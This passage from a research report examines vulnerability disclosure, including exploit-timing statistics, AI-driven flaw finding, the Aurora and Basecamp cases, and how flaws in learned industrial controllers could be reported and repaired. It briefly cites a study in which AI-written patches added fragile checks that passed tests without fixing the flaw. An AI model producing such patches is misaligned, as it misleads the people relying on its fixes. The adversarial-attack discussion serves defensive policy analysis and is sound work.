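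A much larger study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), reached a less favourable result. It compared flaws published through full disclosure with flaws published through limited disclosure, in which the maker or security companies were told first. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, recorded in 2006 and 2007 according to Bhattacharya's summary of the study. Mitra and Ransbotham used separate statistical models for how fast attacks spread from firm to firm, each firm's daily risk of a first attack, and the number of attacks.

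Full disclosure made attacks start earlier, spread faster and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks stayed about the same because they also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier analysis of 960 clients of a security company, found only a slight increase in the number of targets reached and a slight fall in total attacks. The finding that attacks come earlier is therefore better supported than any finding about their number.

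In a summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that full disclosure also made firms install protection sooner, because attacks ended earlier. They decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their inference is plausible, but the alerts recorded attacks, not repairs. Flaws that researchers chose to disclose fully may also have differed from the rest in ways the models did not account for.

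For a plant, the timing of attacks matters more than the total number. A plant that needs six months to install a part gains little if attacks die out after four, because it would still be vulnerable during all of them.

### Whether publication speeds repair

There is good evidence that software vendors patch flaws sooner when the flaws are published. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that collected vulnerability reports. Disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch a flaw, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies selling closed software.

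Makers also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with makers and gave them useful analysis. So both private coordination and public pressure seem to help. Arora, Telang and Xu had earlier concluded from a theoretical model that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best, and that a coordinator could push makers to patch on time by shortening the period of secrecy.

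All this concerns the release of a patch, not whether owners install it.

### What attack code changes

The honeypot study contains a simple model of why published attack code matters. Suppose an attacker can make κ attempts at a cost of c each, and gains ρ from each success. Let n be the share of computers that had the flaw to begin with, θ the share of those since repaired, and C₀ the cost of obtaining working attack code. The expected gain from one attempt is ρn(1 − θ), so an attack pays if

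C₀ < κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c]

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at $1 each and gains $10 per success, and half of all computers have the flaw. If nobody has made repairs, the attacker would expect to make $4,000 before the cost of developing the code. The attack is therefore unprofitable if development costs $5,000. If somebody publishes code that costs only $500 to adapt, the attack becomes profitable and stays so until owners have repaired 70 per cent of the vulnerable computers.

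This describes criminals who attack at random for money. A state that wants to disable one power station gains nothing from the other 999 attempts and may not care about the $4,500 saved.

Most published exploits, or pieces of attack code, seem to go unused. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks on software, found more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws registered in 2025, roughly a fifth of that year's total. During the year, it added 884 flaws to its list of those known to have been used in attacks, and about 420 of these were registered in 2025. Even if all 420 had public code, no attack was known for 96 per cent of the flaws with code. AI had generated much of the increase in exploits, including some that did not work.

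Attackers don't always depend on public code either. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Neither figure measures how much a particular release of code raises the risk, because code tends to appear for the flaws that interest attackers most. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar flaws with and without public code.

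### How much time defenders have now

Current figures for the time from disclosure to attack appear to conflict. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days, while Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a mean of minus seven days. The earlier values in Google's series come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

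| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Google Cloud: mean time from the release of a patch to the first attack | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) |

A negative number means the average attack began before the patch came out. The two measures start from different events, and a few flaws that attackers used long before anyone else knew of them can pull a mean below zero, but both measures have fallen. The median of two to five days that Lbath and colleagues reported is shorter because it covers only flaws exploited soon after disclosure.

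The range of times between publication and first attack is more useful to an operator than any average. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23 per cent by the day of publication, compared with 29 per cent in 2025. No disclosure policy could have given defenders time to patch those. Another 30 per cent had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, so owners who patch slowly are still at risk long after publication.

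Attackers can quickly exploit a published flaw that suits them. An AI-based research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported from Google's research that one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more were doing so within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements because this is easier than finding new flaws. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

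### More flaws than anyone can fix

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. VulnCheck counted 100,222 that afternoon. A second tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

The number of flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, has stayed near 1.4 per cent of the number newly published, with a peak of 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023. This share can stay low even as attacks increase. In the first half of 2026, the number of exploited flaws rose 10 per cent from the previous six months, while publications rose 45 per cent. VulnCheck cautions that attacks may follow publication by months or years. So far, flaws found with AI have been no more likely to be exploited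 than others, with 14 of 1,061 (1.3 per cent) exploited.

Software flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Since April 2026 the AI company Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which lets partners use its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and keeps a public ledger of the results, which held 37,966 findings by 2 November. A critical review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes were new since early September, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in the same period.

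Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached the maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, so dividing 217 by that total would be unfair to them. The review counted 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On that basis, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about.

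The true figure is probably higher. VulnCheck linked 442 registered vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed, which suggests the ledger is out of date. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's figures and found that only part of the criticism held up.

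AI models can find possible software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company's staff had been able to review about 6,000. The new service scans projects that volunteer for it, and VulnCheck objects that it shifts the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor, but had not yet assessed the other nine.

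AI can write patches too, but less reliably than it finds flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested whether two leading models of mid-2026 could repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without breaking something else. Often they blocked only some routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

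These delays are a problem for coordinated disclosure, which assumes that someone can fix a flaw before the deadline. In July, VulnCheck counted more than 150 findings that had passed Anthropic's own deadline and were still unpublished. Withholding them broke the promise to publish, which pushes makers to act, but publishing them would have exposed users whose software had no fix. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure accelerated attacks most in periods when many flaws came out at once. If that still holds, releasing full details is riskier in 2026 than when they collected their data.

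### The Aurora generator test

On 4 March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory tested whether a remote attacker could wreck a generator. They wrecked it by opening and closing circuit breakers, which forced its rotating parts out of alignment. The US government warned the industry privately. NRC's *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013), an index of records at the US nuclear regulator, lists a memo calling the chief nuclear officers of power reactors to a mandatory special meeting on 13 June 2007.

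CNN broadcast a video of the shaking, smoking generator that September, so the public knew that the attack was possible, but most technical details stayed restricted. The Department of Homeland Security released them by accident in July 2014. SecurityWeek reported that the department had received a request for records on Operation Aurora, an unrelated hacking campaign against Google and other companies, and sent more than 800 pages about the generator test instead.

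According to Utility Dive, the pages included the locations of sensitive equipment, and their release may have made matters worse for utilities. But Dale Peterson, founder of the industrial security company Digital Bond, wrote that most of the pages were weekly reports that repeated the previous week's items, and he advised readers to skip to page 750.

The weakness was still considered a threat seven years after the test. Utilities had to fit or adjust protective equipment at each site, and some had not done so despite a private warning and the extra time that secrecy gave them. The secrecy may have denied some attackers the method. But the later attacks on Ukrainian and Polish energy companies did not destroy generators this way, either before or after the release, and the intruders had simpler means. This one case can't show whether seven years of secrecy prevented any attacks.

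### Project Basecamp

On 19 January 2012, at a Digital Bond conference, Peterson's Project Basecamp team presented flaws in programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate valves, motors and switches in plants. The controllers came from GE, Koyo, Rockwell, Schneider and Schweitzer. The team had not warned the manufacturers or ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial equipment, and it released attack code for the GE device, according to CISA's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*.

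Peterson argued that such attacks had long existed in theory but "were difficult to demonstrate to a Plant Manager", so his team built them into Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use every day. He told SecurityWeek that he hoped customers and consultants would press manufacturers to add basic protection "after decades of neglect". Many of the controllers accepted commands from anyone who could reach them, so he was asking manufacturers to change the design.

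In an alert, ICS-CERT objected that the release "increases the potential for cyber attack on these devices", especially those connected to the internet. Chemical Facility Security News (2012) quoted the alert and complained that people were arguing about the disclosure instead of the danger to real plants.

Soon afterwards, the security company Tenable worked with Digital Bond to add seven checks to its scanning software. The checks looked for factory settings and exposed files on three makes of device, so owners could find out whether a plant had the problem without attacking it. Only Tenable, not the public, needed the attack code for these checks.

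Makers were slower to change. In June 2022, ten years after Basecamp, the security company Forescout published 56 flaws in industrial equipment from ten makers under the name OT:ICEFALL, and traced them to the same kind of insecure design. Plants keep controllers for decades, so a better design reaches them slowly even if the maker adopts it at once. Peterson's pressure may have helped individual products, but it did not bring the general improvement he wanted. No study has established whether attackers made much use of the tools.

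### Poland's decision to publish

CERT Polska faced a different choice in 2026, because the attackers already knew the method. Intruders had shut down a turbine at a Polish heat and power plant, and more than seven months later, on 8 August, CERT Polska described how they had got in through a private mobile network. Its head, Marcin Dudek, presented the details at DEF CON, a large security conference in Las Vegas.

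CERT Polska explained in its announcement, *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), that surveys had found the same faulty configuration at many Polish organisations and that it believed the problem was widespread abroad. It gave this as its reason for adding recommendations to the report. It made no broader argument for publishing, but the problem's apparent spread abroad supports one, because CERT Polska had no list of every foreign operator with such a network and a public report was the practical way to reach them.

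Publishing still carried a risk because other groups could copy the attack route. The team knew of no earlier real attack that had used it, so the idea was new to most of those groups. But operators also learned of a weakness that they could reduce mostly by changing how their networks were set up, which is much less work than replacing a controller. Whether publication was worthwhile depends on how many operators have made that change.

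### When repair is quick, slow or impossible

Publishing a flaw is easiest to justify when nobody uses the flawed system yet. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on it that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of the keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so a key reduced from 128 bits to 64 would take about 2⁶⁴ steps to break instead of 2¹²⁸.

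HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Publishing the attack couldn't harm users because HAWK had none, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard. Publishing an attack on an experimental grid controller that runs only in a simulator is a similar case, unless the method also works on controllers in service.

For products that update automatically, the evidence favours telling the maker first and publishing the flaw at a set deadline. Disclosure led makers to patch sooner, but full disclosure also led to earlier attacks. Once the patch is out, keeping the flaw secret does little good because attackers can find it by studying the patch. The BeyondTrust case suggests that flaws now have to be repaired within days.

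When each owner has to make the repair, the case for publishing a warning and a remedy is stronger than the case for publishing a working attack. Sites remained exposed for years after the private warnings about Aurora, and industrial equipment did not change much faster after Basecamp released its tools. Tenable's checks helped owners directly and were much less useful to attackers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, publication reduced exposure only if more than three-quarters of sites made the repair, and there is no sign that this happened within a few months in either industrial case.

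There is little evidence about what happens after publication when equipment in service cannot be repaired. Attacks on the honeypots fell after publication even when no patch existed, which suggests that a warning can still help if users can take other precautions. An operator might disconnect a device from outside networks, add an independent interlock or return to manual control. If none of these is practical, publishing the attack code makes an attacker's work easier without making the owner any safer.

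## Can flaws in a learned controller be reported and repaired like software bugs?

In ordinary software, someone reports a bug to the company that owns the program, a programmer corrects the faulty lines, and the company sends users a patch. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number, so a plant's security staff can check whether their version of the program has it. This process works because most bugs have an owner, a location and a fix, but a weakness in a learned policy may lack one or more of these.

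### Owner, location and patch

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, some of them from CERT/CC, used two thought experiments to apply the CVE system to machine learning. They imagined giving one CVE number to a flaw in a training algorithm and another to a flaw in a single trained model. The trained model fitted the system fairly well, since it has versions and can stay in use for years. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, a supplier usually assigns numbers to flaws in products that it owns, develops or maintains. The algorithm fitted badly because nobody owns gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network's weights.

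A plant controller bought from one supplier has an owner, but a fault in its learned policy has no clear location. Engineers cannot delete a bad response from the policy the way a programmer deletes a bad line of code. They have to retrain the policy, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the flaw, so much of the earlier test evidence no longer applies.

A short calculation shows how much evidence that can be. If a policy completes n independent test runs without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level satisfies

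(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, engineers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent in the conditions they tested. Retraining the controller resets this count to zero. A supplier can repeat simulated runs overnight, but cannot quickly repeat months of operation on the real plant. The failure rate also doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who searches for the rare failure instead of waiting for it.

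### The CSET report of 2022

Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave policymakers the first full statement of the problem in *Securing AI* (2022). They identified four ways in which flaws in machine learning tend to differ from software bugs. Some of these differences apply to learned controllers better than others.

They expected patches to be expensive and incomplete. In one competition to protect image classifiers, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and it remained vulnerable more than half the time. OpenAI left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Learned controllers are much smaller and can be quick to train, and ANYmal's policy lost little performance when retrained. The main expense for these controllers is more likely to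 be proving that the new policy is safe.

Lohn and Hoffman also warned that many systems would stay vulnerable because their makers could not or would not fix them. They compared this with the 2017 WannaCry attack, which hit Britain's National Health Service hard because it still used old Windows XP computers. The comparison suits industrial equipment because it may run for decades. Retraining a policy requires the simulator, the reward formula and the training program. If the supplier has gone out of business or thrown these away after 15 years, the owner may have a working policy that nobody can repair.

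A third difference is that each user may have a slightly different model. The Yokkaichi policy, for example, was built for one tower. A supplier with 20 such customers could not tell from a version number which policies had a given weakness, and would have to test all 20.

The fourth difference concerns attack code, which Lohn and Hoffman found to be unreliable outside the laboratory and more useful for warning defenders than for carrying out attacks. They therefore recommended including it in disclosures more often so that security teams could test their own models. This is reasonable for code written against a research simulator, which an attacker would still have to adapt to a real plant, but it applies poorly to code already fitted to a particular machine. The attack on ANYmal worked on the real robot much as it had in simulation.

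They concluded that disclosure should emphasize mitigations more, which reduce the harm without removing the flaw, and should inform users as well as suppliers. An operator can tighten the limits on a policy's commands or add a sensor without waiting for anyone. But few operators could retrain a policy themselves, so the supplier remains responsible for the repair.

### The 2023 workshop recommendations

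In July 2022, CSET and a Stanford University programme held a workshop for security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported the views most participants supported. Lohn and Spring helped organise the workshop, so its agreement with their earlier work is not fully independent confirmation.

Participants acknowledged that AI flaws differed from software bugs, but did not think the differences justified a separate reporting system. They recommended extending the CVE list and coordinated disclosure to cover AI, and training security teams before asking them to handle AI flaws. They also wanted organisations to share information about attacks, because companies had no trusted forum for doing so and no standard way of tracking which models and datasets they used. They said governments should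 provide places to test AI models as well as write standards.

They favoured openness about important trade-offs, such as accepting weaker security for better performance, but many stressed that this should not mean disclosing every vulnerability to the public. They also advised against new anti-hacking laws aimed at attacks on AI, since malicious attacks were probably already illegal.

Musser and colleagues asked how an organisation should choose between taking a vulnerable system offline and leaving it running with mitigations, but did not propose an answer. For industrial equipment, that choice matters more than the reporting form.

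### How vulnerability databases treat model flaws

In October 2025, the CVE Board discussed a draft playbook on when an AI flaw should get a CVE number (CVE Board, 2025). The working group responsible for it said that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that all machine learning is susceptible to altered inputs, so assigning CVEs for this to individual models would tell users nothing they could act on. It allows one possible exception, a deliberately backdoored model, because the tampered weights are a distinct file that people can track. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and software, so it has an interest in where the blame falls.

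The argument against assigning CVE numbers is strong for weaknesses that every model shares. It is weaker for a controller that fails in one particular way and works properly after retraining, as ANYmal's did. Operators could then use the number to identify exactly which version to replace. A possible precedent is CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that the company fixed by improving its machine-learning models.

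Suppliers have considerable influence over whether a flaw gets a number, because the organisation whose scope fits the flaw best gets the first chance to assign one. OpenAI (2025), for instance, assigns numbers to security flaws in its software but excludes unsafe model behaviour, which it asks people to report through other channels. A supplier of plant controllers could likewise assign numbers to software flaws but exclude unsafe behaviour by the learned controller.

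Existing vulnerability records contain few attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57 per cent of them, roughly 2,000, concerned AI. A third of those involved attacks on the AI itself, and the rest were ordinary flaws in the software used to build or run it. These figures don't measure how common model flaws are, because the CVE list mostly excludes such flaws.

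### Where someone could report a flaw in a control policy

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, described the reporting of AI harms as largely ad hoc and proposed a process modelled on software vulnerability disclosure. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggested coordination centres that would label each report so that companies and agencies could subscribe to the labels relevant to them.

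The most developed proposal is a working reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. The researchers then built a form that produces one standard report and can send it to many recipients at once. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

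This table uses their comparison to show some of the channels that accept reports about any maker's AI system.

| Channel | What people can report | Required fields |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 |
| CISA's incident form | Security incidents | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 |

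Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI for general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. They did not consult power companies or plant operators, and they left for future work the flaws that spread through shared training data or components. A flaw in a valve controller could be reported on the form, but the report might not reach anyone who knows what the valve does.

The best existing way to report such flaws is probably CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, which covers both industrial control systems and AI. People submit reports through an online platform at Carnegie Mellon and can stay anonymous. CISA also has access to specialists in each critical industry.

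The programme's description doesn't mention learned policies, and its legal definition of a vulnerability refers to defeating a security control. A policy that opens the wrong valve because of a false reading may not defeat one. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide from CISA and its partners, defines a vulnerability more broadly, as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. This definition fits a learned policy much better, so a reporter would have good grounds for asking CISA to take the case.

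### First report: one supplier's plant controller

Suppose a researcher finds that small errors in two temperature readings make one supplier's controller overheat a reactor. The researcher tells the supplier privately and, if nobody replies, tells CISA. The supplier knows its customers, so it can warn all of them within days.

The supplier may object that anyone able to falsify those readings could do more harm. Spring and colleagues similarly argue that the limits researchers place on the size of an attacker's change to a file may be unrealistic, because an attacker who can write to a file can usually change it as much as they like. The researcher's best answer would be that ordinary sensor faults could produce the same errors, or that the plant's alarms would detect larger ones.

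Before the supplier has a repair, operators can tighten the fixed limits on the policy's commands, check the interlocks, or return to conventional control. Meanwhile, the supplier reproduces the failure in its simulator, retrains the policy, and trains new attackers against it. The new policy then needs a trial in which it only gives advice. This trial lasted six months at Yokkaichi, but that was a first installation, and a revised policy might need only one month. If the supplier's work takes eight weeks, the whole repair would take roughly 12 to 34 weeks.

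A 90-day deadline, just under 13 weeks, would barely cover the quickest case. If a supplier doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, whether or not a fix exists. If the fix includes a new sensor, installation may have to wait for planned maintenance. In a plant that shuts down once every two years, the average wait would be a year for a report that arrives at a random time.

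Delaying publication is useful here because few people need to know about the flaw and all of them can act on the information. Most of the safety benefit comes in the first weeks, while operators put temporary protection in place. If every affected plant has gone back to safe conventional control, further delay mainly keeps operators from being pressured to switch the policy back on too soon. If some plants cannot run without the policy, the delay protects them until its replacement is ready.

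### Second report: a common way of training

Suppose another researcher finds the same weakness in several policies trained with one popular method. Before blaming the method, the researcher has to rule out other causes. The policies may have learned in the same simulator or control the same equipment, and this kind of overlap helps explain why attacks on one grid controller worked on others. Testing policies from different simulators and suppliers could take months.

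If the flaw is in the training method, there is no owner to notify. The researcher could inform the maintainers of popular training software, who might change a default setting within weeks, but that would help only future policies, not those already in service. Suppliers seldom reveal how they train their products, and no public list links products to methods. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap among publicly available AI models, which apparently lacked processes for deciding who owns and maintains a model during its life.

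In a March 2020 note, CERT/CC warned that an attacker who could influence the inputs to a neural network trained by gradient descent could make it misclassify them. CERT/CC notified no suppliers, because the problem was not specific to any product, and knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training and several layers of ordinary security.

Assigning the flaw a CVE number would not solve this problem. When Spring and colleagues tried to score the gradient-descent flaw on the standard severity scale, they got the maximum of 10, because scorers must assume a reasonable worst case and the method might be used in a car. They suspected that the scale was unsuitable. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix every flaw that has a CVE number, which is impossible when no fix exists. Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to list the problem as a general type of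 weakness.

Private warnings also become harder to keep secret as more suppliers receive them. In a hypothetical case where 40 suppliers use the method and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. With three recipients, it would be about 6 per cent. Leaving suppliers out would reduce the risk, but their customers would get no warning.

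Each supplier that does hear of the problem has to repeat the process in the first report, so repairs could take from a few months to several years, and some may never happen. A short delay before publication would give coordinators time to look for affected suppliers and prepare a test for the weakness. Waiting for a complete fix could delay publication indefinitely, and operators who would have switched off their controllers would not know to do so. Labelled reports like those proposed in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* could help, because a supplier could subscribe to reports about the methods it uses without revealing those methods to everyone.

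### Switching the controller off

Learned controllers seem harder to repair than software, but operators can do without many of them, which isn't true of most software. A hospital cannot easily work without its operating system, whereas the Yokkaichi plant can switch off its policy and return to conventional control without a patch or even an understanding of the weakness. Spring and colleagues count retiring a vulnerable system as a fix, so by their definition the flaw is fixed while the policy stays off.

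Going back to manual control can be expensive. The Yokkaichi policy used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, so switching it off would raise steam use by about two-thirds, from 60 units to 100. Operators would also have to adjust the valves by hand again. A company can bear this for a few months, but after a year it may be tempted to turn the flawed policy back on.

A report lets the operator switch over at a calm moment, before any attack. Switching off during an attack is much harder, because someone has to notice the problem and take control before the equipment reaches a dangerous state:

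(distance to the safety limit) ÷ (speed of approach) > time to notice + time to take over

If the level in a tank is 10 units below its limit and rising by half a unit a minute, the staff have 20 minutes before it reaches the limit. That is enough if they need five minutes to notice the problem and five to act. The simulated walking robot fell too quickly under attack for a person to step in.

Conventional control also has to be ready. Engineers may have modified the plant since they last tuned the old controller, and CISA warns in its guidance on industrial AI that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment safely without it. Regularly running the plant under conventional control would maintain those skills and show whether the old controller still works, but would sacrifice some of the learned controller's savings.

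Switching back to the conventional controller does not help if it uses the same falsified sensor. Where several controllers work together, as at Fadhili, switching one back can also disrupt the others. Musser and colleagues cite such side effects as a reason organisations may prefer to keep a flawed model in place with mitigations. If an alarm switches the policy off automatically, an attacker could trigger the alarm, so the plant must be able to run safely on the conventional controller for as long as necessary.

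Switching off the learned controller is therefore safest for a slow process with a recently tested conventional controller, trained staff and separate sensors. A legged robot has no such fallback while it is walking. Its owner can safely park it until the maker supplies a new policy, but it does no work in the meantime.

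## What do current rules require, and what lies between full publication and silence?

A researcher who has reported a weakness in a learned controller still has to decide how much of the attack to publish, and few rules govern that decision. Conferences can refuse a paper but cannot stop the researcher from posting it online. Courts and governments can forbid publication but seldom do. Several conferences press researchers to release their code, so many who write attack papers face more pressure to publish than to hold back.

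### What the conferences ask for

Much of the research on attacks against RL appears at machine-learning conferences such as ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, or at security conferences such as USENIX Security.

In 2026 ICML required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Authors who saw nothing unusual in their work could copy a stock paragraph saying it had many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, which only comments, while the programme chairs make the decision. In extreme cases the chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality.

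Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should discuss risks "directly associated with the proposed methods" but need not cover every speculative misuse of a general-purpose method. A paper on tampered simulators could fit either description, because its method works for almost any task but its only function is to corrupt policies.

NeurIPS asks authors in a checklist whether their paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". Authors may answer no, as *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) did, with the explanation "We did not address any negative societal impacts." The omission probably matters little in a paper about statistical testing. NeurIPS (2026) sought volunteer ethics reviewers for its 2026 conference, each to read up to five papers.

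Under ICLR's code of ethics, researchers should avoid harm, and the conference's review form has a box marked "Flag for ethics review". Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found that reviewers had ticked it for 2,498 of about 48,000 submissions. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX Security required authors to attest that "the team's next-step plans (e.g., after publication) are ethical" and to add an appendix on ethics. For 2027, it only recommends the ethics appendix, though it still warns that "papers may be rejected on ethical grounds". It continues to require an appendix explaining how to obtain the paper's code and data, or why they can't be obtained.

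### Have conferences refused papers?

Conferences do reject papers over ethics, but the best-documented cases involve missing paperwork or the researchers' conduct, not dangerous results. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that USENIX Security rejected over 20 per cent of first-round submissions in 2025, when it first required an ethics section, mainly because that section was missing. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions.

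The most widely discussed dispute concerned a paper that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted in 2021. Its authors had sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux maintainers, without their consent, to see whether they would accept it. The authors' university review board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. The authors withdrew the paper after protests about how they had treated the maintainers, not about what readers might do with the findings.

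Rejecting a paper does not keep its attack secret. ICML and USENIX both allow authors to post papers online during review. One of the 20 researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one leading security conference and accepted at another. Some conferences have published a disputed paper with a statement about it on the first page, but copies on public servers often lack the statement.

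The rules on code differ more than the rules on ethics. ICML counts the availability of code in a paper's favour and publishes the supplementary material of every accepted paper as first submitted, so attack code included for reviewers to check becomes public if the paper is accepted. USENIX lets authors show code to reviewers in confidence and accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release it. For 2026, USENIX gave exploits for unknown flaws as an example of what authors might withhold. If reviewers rejected the justification, the authors had to release the code or lose their place at the conference. The USENIX rules better suit authors who want expert checking without wide release.

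### Do impact statements change anything?

NeurIPS first required impact statements in 2020. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) examined that year's statements and found that about 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The others tended to discuss benefits more than harms.

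Checklists have not solved the problem. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied the 23 checklist answers for each of 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. They found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Some of those papers may carry little risk, but two other findings are better evidence of carelessness: 44.9 per cent of the explanations for answering "no" were poor or empty, and 6 per cent of the checklists contained contradictions.

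Security researchers write about ethics mainly when they have a flaw to report or people to study. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from four leading conferences in 2024. They found that 839 did not discuss ethics, 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and only 159 discussed balancing or reducing risks. Many of the 839 were theoretical or proposed better system designs. The count also excludes studies that researchers dropped for ethical reasons.

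Nishi and colleagues tested whether criticism changes the research itself. They traced 446 papers that reviewers had flagged and that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, then compared each submission with the version that later appeared publicly elsewhere.

| What changed after the ethics flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Procedures and methods | 57 |
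| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Mainly methods | 5 |

In 83 per cent of cases, the authors ignored the concern or only rewrote the text. They often made concessions while reviewers could still raise a score, and dropped them after rejection. The study would have missed projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. It also covers every kind of ethical concern and does not report attack papers separately.

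Part of the explanation is that reviewers see a paper after the experiments are finished. Nishi and colleagues propose an ethics review at an early stage and a requirement that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect, although two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using a language model. An ethics statement may therefore influence a conscientious author's next project more than it influences the paper it appears in.

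### What the law requires

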